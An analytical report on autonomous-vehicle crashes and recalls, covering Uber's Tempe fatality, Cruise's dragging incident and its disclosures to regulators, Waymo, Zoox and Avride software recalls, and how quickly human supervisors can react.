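Besides delaying braking by one second, Uber's software limited how quickly the braking force could build up. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Even if it had started to brake at once, under that limit it would still have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the force build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. Uber reported no increase in false alarms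 from the new settings, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The companies fixed both problems before Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash.

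Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When the braking would have started, the car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results when it tested a real XC90 on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

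### The operator and the company

Uber relied on its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies. Its rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. Cabin video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

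The car's video misleadingly makes the road look too dark for anyone to have seen Herzberg, who becomes visible only two seconds before the impact. Four days after the crash, the police recreated the scene with the same car at the same time of night. The officer driving it could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away, although he was driving at only 5 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. This estimate is cautious, because the Volvo needed only about 21 metres to stop under full braking, a distance it covered in little more than the last second. An operator already watching her could have decided very late, but Vasquez had to look up, recognise the danger and react in that one second.

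In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed Vasquez's failure to monitor the road first. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

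Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB thought this change removed a safeguard, since a colleague in the next seat might have seen Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to watch the road.

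Supervisors could have discovered the problem earlier from the cabin cameras, but they seldom watched the recordings, and mostly did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control and had received an award for her performance.

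Uber's software and staffing decisions made each other more dangerous. Suppressing the brakes was defensible only if an operator was watching the road, but the company had halved the number of people watching and rarely checked on those who remained. Arizona did not examine these arrangements, and it required no application from a company testing with a person in the car.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It also set up a safety department. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of the technology, at the end of 2020.

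Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB's statement of probable cause also lists Vasquez's conduct first, but the agency does not assign legal blame, and most of its findings about the crash concern other people's decisions.

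### Which change would have saved Herzberg?

The best evidence is for leaving Volvo's emergency braking on. The track test and the simulation both suggest that it would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. It also would not have needed Uber's software to predict Herzberg's path correctly or the operator to be paying attention.

Keeping her movement history would probably also have helped, by letting the car react much earlier. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than four seconds left. But that version also allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk and included other improvements, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history helped by itself. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash too, but a company can switch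 on a braking system more reliably than it can keep someone alert through dozens of uneventful trips.

In the Tempe crash, misclassifying Herzberg became dangerous because the prediction software discarded her tracking history each time her classification changed, and the planning rules then delayed and limited the braking. "Perception failure" is a poor description of the crash because a car can avoid an object without knowing whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian, provided it predicts where the object is going.

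### How the Cruise robotaxi came to hit the woman

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street in San Francisco. A woman had started to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's data.

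| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The robotaxi detects the woman and correctly classifies her as a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The robotaxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
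| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to steer and brake |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second and sets off again |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The robotaxi's software had estimated paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it planned the robotaxi's path by checking only whether either of them would get in the way. It did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other, or for where the woman might go if they did. So the robotaxi didn't slow down when the Nissan hit her, and it sped up slightly, to 19.1 mph, while the Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof and then threw her off.

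Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Its own figures cast doubt on this. It calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Software should need far less than two seconds to respond to a collision in the next lane, if its designers planned for one.

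Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. It added a reaction time of two to three seconds to the 1.1 or 1.2 seconds needed to brake to a halt, and the total exceeded the 2.9 seconds available. But this calculation is too pessimistic, because a car takes longer to reach the same point when it is braking. By Exponent's 0.78-second figure, a driver who braked within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped in time. That is near the fast end of Exponent's range of reaction times, so only a quick driver might have avoided her. The redacted passages may contain a further argument for Exponent's view.

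### Why the robotaxi drove on

The second movement was much easier to avoid. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond differently to collisions according to their estimated severity, which depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. After the most serious ones, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay put. After some others, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. This time, several errors combined:

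1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for locating collisions could see only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact.
3. A side impact counted as less severe, so the software chose to pull over.
4. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

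The Cruise car then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others. The car stopped immediately because its software interpreted this mismatch as a malfunction, not because it had recognised a person. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since Cruise's cars could otherwise travel up to 100 feet or a whole block looking for a place to pull over.

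Cruise made its cars pull over because a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can cause further crashes or block an ambulance. Smart Cities Dive notes that people had complained of stranded Cruise cars, and of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, almost since the service began. But the pull-over rule allowed a car to drive away from a collision without locating the person or object it had hit. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

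Correcting the map label might have prevented the dragging, because the robotaxi would then have treated its position as a place to stop, but the correction would have helped only at this location. The better single change is a rule that the car stays where it is after hitting a person or an unidentified object until somebody has checked that it can move safely. This rule would work even if the map and the estimate of the impact were both wrong. It would not have prevented the first impact or stopped the wheel from running over the pedestrian, and it would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a trivial bump.

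"Perception failure" describes the Cruise crash better than the one in Tempe, but still incompletely. Carrier Management (2024) summarised Exponent's findings as three errors: where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car was. These are all mistakes about the surroundings, and the list leaves out the planner's failure to predict that the Nissan might throw her into the lane, as well as the rule that let the car move while those mistakes were possible. Wrong classification, which mattered so much in Tempe, made no difference to the dragging, because Cruise's software treated a collision with any object other than a vehicle as a collision with a pedestrian.

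In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one. Vogt had called the crash an extremely rare event. The recall filing estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

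### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise staff learned of the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted on an internal channel that the car had moved again after the impact, and senior managers discussed it at meetings from 6 a.m. More than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials later that morning. By then, the managers were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan.

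Before the briefing, NHTSA sent questions about how the car had behaved after the impact and whether the software or remote staff could have known that the woman was trapped. In Cruise's notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly". At the briefing, Cruise's staff described the crash but did not mention the dragging. They intended to show it through a 45-second video and answer any questions, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video. NHTSA received the full video within hours.

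California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only part of the video and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees recalled playing the whole video, and a forensic review could not determine which version they had shown. Cruise showed journalists only a clip that ended at the impact, and kept telling them until the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician had described it.

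The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later acknowledged that the department had cited the non-disclosure as part of its reason. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. In *Cruise report*, Luu suspected that most of the journalists whose coverage of these findings he had read had not read the firm's report.

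Later events make the finding on intent harder to accept. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from its first written reports to the agency. California's utilities regulator had also fined it $112,500.

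The penalties were small compared with the loss of the permits. Cruise resumed some driving with safety operators in 2024 but never restored its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme that December. As a result, nobody knows how well the recalled software would have handled a similar collision on the road.

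## What do robotaxi recalls say the software got wrong?

Robotaxi companies have recalled their software after cars hit a bus, a towed pickup, a utility pole and several gates, and after others drove into floodwater, smoke and closed motorway lanes. The companies say that most of these cars had detected the object or hazard and that the software error came afterward. A recall filing is often the only public explanation of the error, and it is seldom longer than a few sentences.

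NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. Of the seven filings by Waymo, Avride and Amazon's Zoox discussed here, only Avride's has an entry there. In the other six, the space is blank or marked "not reported", so readers have to infer the cause from the company's description of the defect.

All the driverless cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so a recall tends to cover all of them. The number of vehicles in a recall filing therefore doesn't measure how serious the fault was. Waymo's recalls grew from 444 vehicles in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026 because the company was operating more cars.

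Many of the filings also describe repairs the company had already finished. Waymo completed its update for gates more than four months before it filed the recall. The table groups the main recalls by the kind of fault described, and counts a wrong choice of speed as a poor choice of path.

| Company and date | Vehicles | Trigger | Kind of fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | A car hit the back of an articulated bus | Wrong prediction | Software |
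| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup | Wrong prediction | Software |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Detected but misjudged | Software and map |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Not specified: detection or response | Software |
| Zoox, May 2025 | 270 | A collision with a car that had stopped | Wrong prediction | Software |
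| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car drove into floodwater | Poor choice of path | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into motorway construction zones | Not detected, or poor choice of path | Software and operating changes |
| Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | A car entered a fire scene in heavy smoke | Not detected | Software |
| Avride, August 2026 | 223 | Unsafe lane changes and swerves | Poor choice of path | Software |
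| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed motorway lanes | Not yet clear | No motorway driving for now |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of a police officer | Detected but misjudged | Software |

### Two collisions with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing front wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle. The tow truck was driving along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

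In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said its software incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. In a blog post, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

This account rules out a complete failure to detect the pickup, because software can't predict the motion of something it hasn't detected. The software may still have misjudged what it detected. For example, it could have measured the pickup's angle correctly without recognising that the two vehicles were attached.

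Waymo named prediction as the fault. Most vehicles travel roughly the way they point, so software can usually predict a vehicle's path from its orientation. Suppose the pickup was moving along the lane at 25 mph (11 metres per second) but pointed 20 degrees away from it. Software using this method would predict that the pickup would move sideways at almost 4 metres per second and leave the lane within a second. A moment later the pickup would still be in the lane, and the software would repeat the prediction. Waymo hasn't published the real angle, speed or prediction, but an error like this would explain why it stressed that the mismatch was persistent.

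A more cautious planner could have prevented the collision despite the wrong prediction. The robotaxi was closing slowly, and its sensors presumably kept measuring the pickup in the same lane. If the planner had allowed for the pickup staying there, the car would have slowed down. Waymo described no fault in the planner, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of the problem was the wrong prediction and how much was a plan that relied on it too heavily.

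Nothing in the filing suggests that the cars were outside their operational design domain. Waymo can keep its cars off motorways or out of snow, but it can't keep them away from badly hitched pickups, because nobody can predict where one will appear.

Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, which is probably true. But two of its cars, running the same software, hit this pickup within minutes of each other. Waymo also didn't steer the second car away in time after the first collision.

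The company began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. None of its later recalls concerns a towed vehicle, but that is only weak evidence that the fix worked, since its cars may rarely have encountered another pickup like this one.

### A bus that bent and a car that stopped

Cruise had recalled 300 vehicles over a similar error the year before. On 23 March 2023, one of its robotaxis ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph after the bus pulled out from a stop and braked. Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said the car had detected both halves of the bus and identified it as a vehicle that bends. When the rear half blocked the car's view of the front half, the software kept predicting where the front half would go and assumed the rear would follow. The car braked too late because it responded to that prediction instead of to the rear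 half slowing down directly ahead.

The software correctly recognised that the bus could bend, which would normally improve its prediction. Here it made the prediction worse, because the software gave more weight to its estimate of a section that had gone out of view than to its measurements of the section still in view. Cruise updated its cars within two days. Its driverless service ended seven months later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so there was little time to test the new software on the road.

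In April 2025, an ordinary car in Las Vegas slowly approached the path of a Zoox robotaxi from the side. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep moving, but the car stopped, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid it. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. Drivers face this ambiguity every day, since a car edging out of a driveway may continue or wait. Planning software can handle this by slowing the robotaxi until the other driver's intention is clear, which would have worked whether the car stopped or kept moving.

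### A pole, some gates and a police officer

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
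- the perception system gave it a "low damage score";
- it was in the car's intended path;
- there was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

Waymo didn't define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A robotaxi needs some such estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects like drifting plastic bags. If that's what the score means, the sensors detected the pole, but the software rated it as safe to hit.

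The map would usually have kept this error from showing, because the car would have stayed away from the pole wherever the map included a hard road edge, even if the software rated the pole as harmless. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added the missing edges to the map. The software change is more valuable because it should also work where the map is out of date.

Waymo's explanation for the gates and chains is much vaguer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected these barriers or how it responded to them, which covers at least two faults. A chain can be hard to detect. If a lidar's beams are a fifth of a degree apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a chain a centimetre thick may return few pulses or none. A closed gate is far easier to detect, so a car that hits one is more likely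 to have misjudged it than missed it.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the narrative of a December 2024 crash in Los Angeles. A Waymo car stopped for a closed gate arm, which then rose to let another vehicle through. The Waymo car tried to proceed and hit the arm at 4 mph. It had stopped correctly for the closed gate but apparently did not allow for the arm coming down again.

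NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more up to 11 December 2024. Waymo released the final version of its fix on 7 November and finished installing it on 26 December, so the last of these collisions happened during the rollout. The company claimed only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

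When NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo in May 2024, the reports included collisions with parked vehicles as well as barriers, and cars that appeared to disobey traffic controls. It closed the case in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls and its analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The investigation had also covered problems at construction zones, and less than a year after it closed, Waymo was recalling cars for driving into them. Those zones were on motorways, where Waymo didn't offer rides to the public until November 2025, after the investigation had ended.

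One of the two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 involved a robotaxi that lost sight of a police officer who had signalled it to stop. The crash happened on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's summary of the filing. The robotaxi stopped as signalled, but cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

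A crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut probably describes the same event. It places the crash in Austin in May 2026, with the robotaxi traveling at 8 mph. In both accounts, the car stopped, then set off again after cross traffic had cleared. The software had evidently interpreted the hand signal correctly at first. It then wrongly treated the instruction as lapsed when the officer disappeared from view, although an order to stop holds until somebody withdraws it. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

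### Smoke and closed motorway lanes

Zoox's 2026 recall is the clearest case of a failure to detect. Zoox stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. On 20 June, one of its empty robotaxis entered an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Firefighters later blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

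A car can drive through smoke, unlike a missed gate or pole, but smoke can hide hazards. If software removed smoke from the sensor data as noise, as developers often do with rain and exhaust fumes, the remaining data could look like an empty road. Zoox had its cars avoid active fires while it worked on an update, which it released on 15 July. The company said it had found no other event of this kind, so there is little evidence yet of whether the fix works.

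In Waymo's construction-zone recall, the software both missed signs and made bad driving decisions. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures including better information about closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

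Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and others gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard. Cones along a closed lane on a fast road can stand 30 metres apart, so software that checks only for collisions treats the gaps as free space. The software has to recognise that the whole row closes the lane, and then give the closure enough weight. If it treats a slow lorry ahead as a bigger problem than a closed lane, it will choose the closed lane. Waymo's school-bus recall of 2025 described a similar error of priority, in which the software put courtesy to other vehicles ahead of the requirement to wait.

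The June update was supposed to correct both faults and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began driving on motorways again on 25 June. Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo restricted its cars' operations so they would encounter fewer closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that three more cars drove through coned-off sections three days later. Waymo said none of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury.

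California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, it also described a Waymo car that had tried to get round a police car holding back traffic. Rivers adds that the robotaxi drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo stopped motorway service nationwide and filed its second recall of 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on a remedy.

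Philip Koopman, an engineer who often criticises the industry's safety claims, had already questioned Waymo's approach after the June recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asks why the company didn't file recalls when it made its first fixes, and whether the fixes are failing because it now relies more on end-to-end machine learning. His question about machine learning has no public answer. The motorway record supports his criticism of the testing, because cars entered closed lanes after the April measures, the June software update and the November restriction.

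The June update may still have had an effect. Waymo listed 13 entries over about five weeks in the spring and 11 over a similar period in the autumn, but it has not published how many miles its cars drove on motorways or how many construction zones they passed in each period. If motorway driving had grown severalfold, a similar number of entries would be a large improvement, although the problem would not be fully fixed.

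### Floods and the edge of the design domain

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. Waymo describes this as a defect on "higher speed roadways", perhaps because the software also accounted for the risk that a stopped car would be hit from behind.

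The sensors had evidently detected the water. Its depth is harder to judge, because a camera sees the surface and not the road below, and lidar pulses often reflect off the surface or disappear into the water. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, but for water that might carry the car away, the software needed a rule to stop unless it had good evidence that the road was passable.

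The filing's account begins on 20 April, but Waymo had some warning before then. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. The published excerpts of the record don't show what Waymo concluded from that event, or whether the two cars made the same error.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how a car responds to floodwater. Service suspensions followed. This kind of fix is quick and protects passengers while engineers develop a better one. But it depends on forecasting floods, so it can miss a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

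The remedy also changes how Waymo could classify the next failure. Before 20 April, the car was allowed on that road and its software made a bad decision. If another car drove into a flood there during a storm today, Waymo could say the car was outside its permitted conditions, even though the danger and the missing rule would be the same. "Outside the design domain" is therefore a weak explanation for a crash unless the company also explains why the car didn't recognise the limit and stop.

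### Avride's lane changes

Avride's cars crashed often enough in Texas to prompt a federal investigation, even though every car had a safety operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 6 May 2026 after reviewing video of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Avride had about 200 cars and had been carrying passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025.

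In some of the videos, the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path. In others, the cars failed to slow down for slow-moving or stopped traffic, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA thought the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" and a lack of competence in these manoeuvres.

A robotaxi has to be somewhat assertive, because a car that waits for a perfect gap may never change lanes in heavy traffic. If another car is 10 metres behind in the next lane and travelling 5 mph faster, it will close the gap in about four and a half seconds, roughly the time a lane change takes. A human driver might move over if the other driver seemed to be making room, but software that always predicts the other driver will brake will eventually be wrong.

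Avride filed a recall for 223 vehicles on 19 August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company attributed the recall to a system that "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The cars veered or merged with little warning, and Avride acknowledged that its operators had too little time to prevent a collision. With low confidence, the system could have slowed the car or alerted the operator.

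Avride's recall covers only some of the problems NHTSA described. It concerns sideways movements such as merging and swerving, and doesn't mention failing to brake for stopped traffic ahead. Some crashes with stationary objects might have involved a bad swerve, but a car that runs into slow traffic in its own lane has a different fault. Avride may have fixed that fault separately, or NHTSA may still be examining it.

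According to Avride, three updates released between 5 January and 26 March fixed the problem, and the last had reached every car by 27 April. The updates limited sideways movement and prevented lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. The company then added a collision warning for operators in case the behaviour returned, and aimed to install it in every car by the end of August. The warning is a sensible precaution, but it can only help if it comes before the car moves sideways.

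There is little evidence on whether the updates worked. According to The Machine Record, Avride said in May that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. The same source links to a report of an Avride car colliding with an SUV in Austin that month, after the last of the three updates. It doesn't specify the manoeuvre involved, so we can't tell from this crash whether the old fault had returned.

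### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has filed crash reports for its Austin robotaxis but no recall that explains them. Press counts of the federal data total 14 crashes by mid-January 2026, about seven months after the service began, and Walford counted four new reports in 2026. For much of this period Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the narratives, leaving only details such as the date, the speed and the type of object. These details don't show what the software got wrong, if anything. A low-speed crash with a fixed object could be the fault of the robotaxi or of a remote worker directing it. If another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, the software might have done nothing wrong, or it might have braked for no reason.

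A complaint about school zones is at an even earlier stage. On 23 September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and linked to three videos. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. It estimated that the allegation concerned 1,000 vehicles, and it listed no crashes.

If the videos are accurate, several faults could explain what they show. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a beacon is flashing, so a car's map can have the right limit but the wrong schedule. The car might also misread the sign, or read it correctly but keep pace with faster traffic. Tesla's logs could show which fault occurred, but videos from the road or the passenger seat generally can't.

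### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's account, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Waymo recalls 3,871 freeway robotaxis after missing construction zone closure warnings*. Waymo reported minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

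Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Using a model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the software reacted faster than a person could have, and a human driver might have injured the child much more severely.

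Waymo's comparison, however, concerns the reaction and apparently gives the human driver the same approach speed. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. Approach speed matters because the braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it in the same distance from just under 16 mph. By the same calculation, Waymo's model driver would have stopped in time from about 9.5 mph, even without counting the shorter distance a slower car covers before the driver reacts.

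Driving slightly slower might therefore have prevented the collision, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Children can run out from behind any parked car, but a robotaxi that crawled past every parked car would hold up traffic on most city streets. Here the car had particular reasons to slow down, including the school, the time of day and the children already in view. A planner can use that evidence by assuming a child might be behind a double-parked SUV and choosing a speed from which the car could stop.

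The Straits Times reported in November that NHTSA and the NTSB had opened investigations. Neither agency has announced a cause, and Waymo has filed no recall over the collision. To judge the approach speed, investigators would need to know when the car identified the school zone and the children, and whether it had slowed for them before it reached 17 mph.

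## Why do human supervisors fail to catch the errors?

A human supervisor may fail to catch an automated car's error because they have stopped watching the road, or because the error leaves even an attentive person too little time to react. These problems need different remedies, since an alarm can get a distracted driver to look back at the road but can't help someone who was already watching and had one second to act. Public records contain examples of both, though NHTSA's data on Autopilot point mostly to inattention.

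### How much time a driver needs

Suppose a car on Autopilot is travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) towards a stopped lorry, and the software doesn't brake. An alert driver needs about 1.5 seconds to notice the problem, decide to brake and press the pedal, and the car covers 47 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 70 metres. The car therefore needs about 117 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 3.7 seconds at its original speed.

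| Lorry visible for | What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (156 metres) | Reacts at once | Stops with 39 metres to spare |
| 5 seconds (156 metres) | Waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake | Hits the lorry at about 40 mph |
| 5 seconds (156 metres) | Looks up after three seconds | Hits the lorry at about 62 mph |
| 2 seconds (63 metres) | Reacts at once | Hits the lorry at about 62 mph |

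Unlike an ordinary driver, a driver using Autopilot has to judge both whether there is a hazard and whether the software will respond to it. Autopilot usually slows down for traffic, and a driver who braked for every vehicle ahead would have no use for it, so the driver waits to see whether the car will brake. In this example, they can safely wait one second but not two.

The calculation assumes a dry road and a driver who only brakes. If the next lane is free, steering round the lorry can take less distance than braking at this speed.

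Supervisors can have much less time to react when the software itself creates the danger. If two cars are side by side, one metre apart, and the software moves one towards the other at one metre per second, they touch after one second. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can't prevent that, however carefully they watch. Avride acknowledged that its operators had too little time to prevent collisions of this kind, and NHTSA is asking whether the same is true of FSD's sudden manoeuvres.

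### What drivers did before the Autopilot crashes

The best data on drivers come from EA22002, NHTSA's engineering analysis of Autopilot. NHTSA examined 143 frontal crashes in detail, and for 109 of them it had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
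| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, which is enough time to stop from 70 mph. In another 42, it was visible for two to five seconds. These are harder to judge without the speeds, because an alert driver needs 3.7 seconds of warning to stop from 70 mph but only 2.8 from 40 mph. Even in the remaining eight, where the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, NHTSA thought that an attentive driver could have made the impact less severe.

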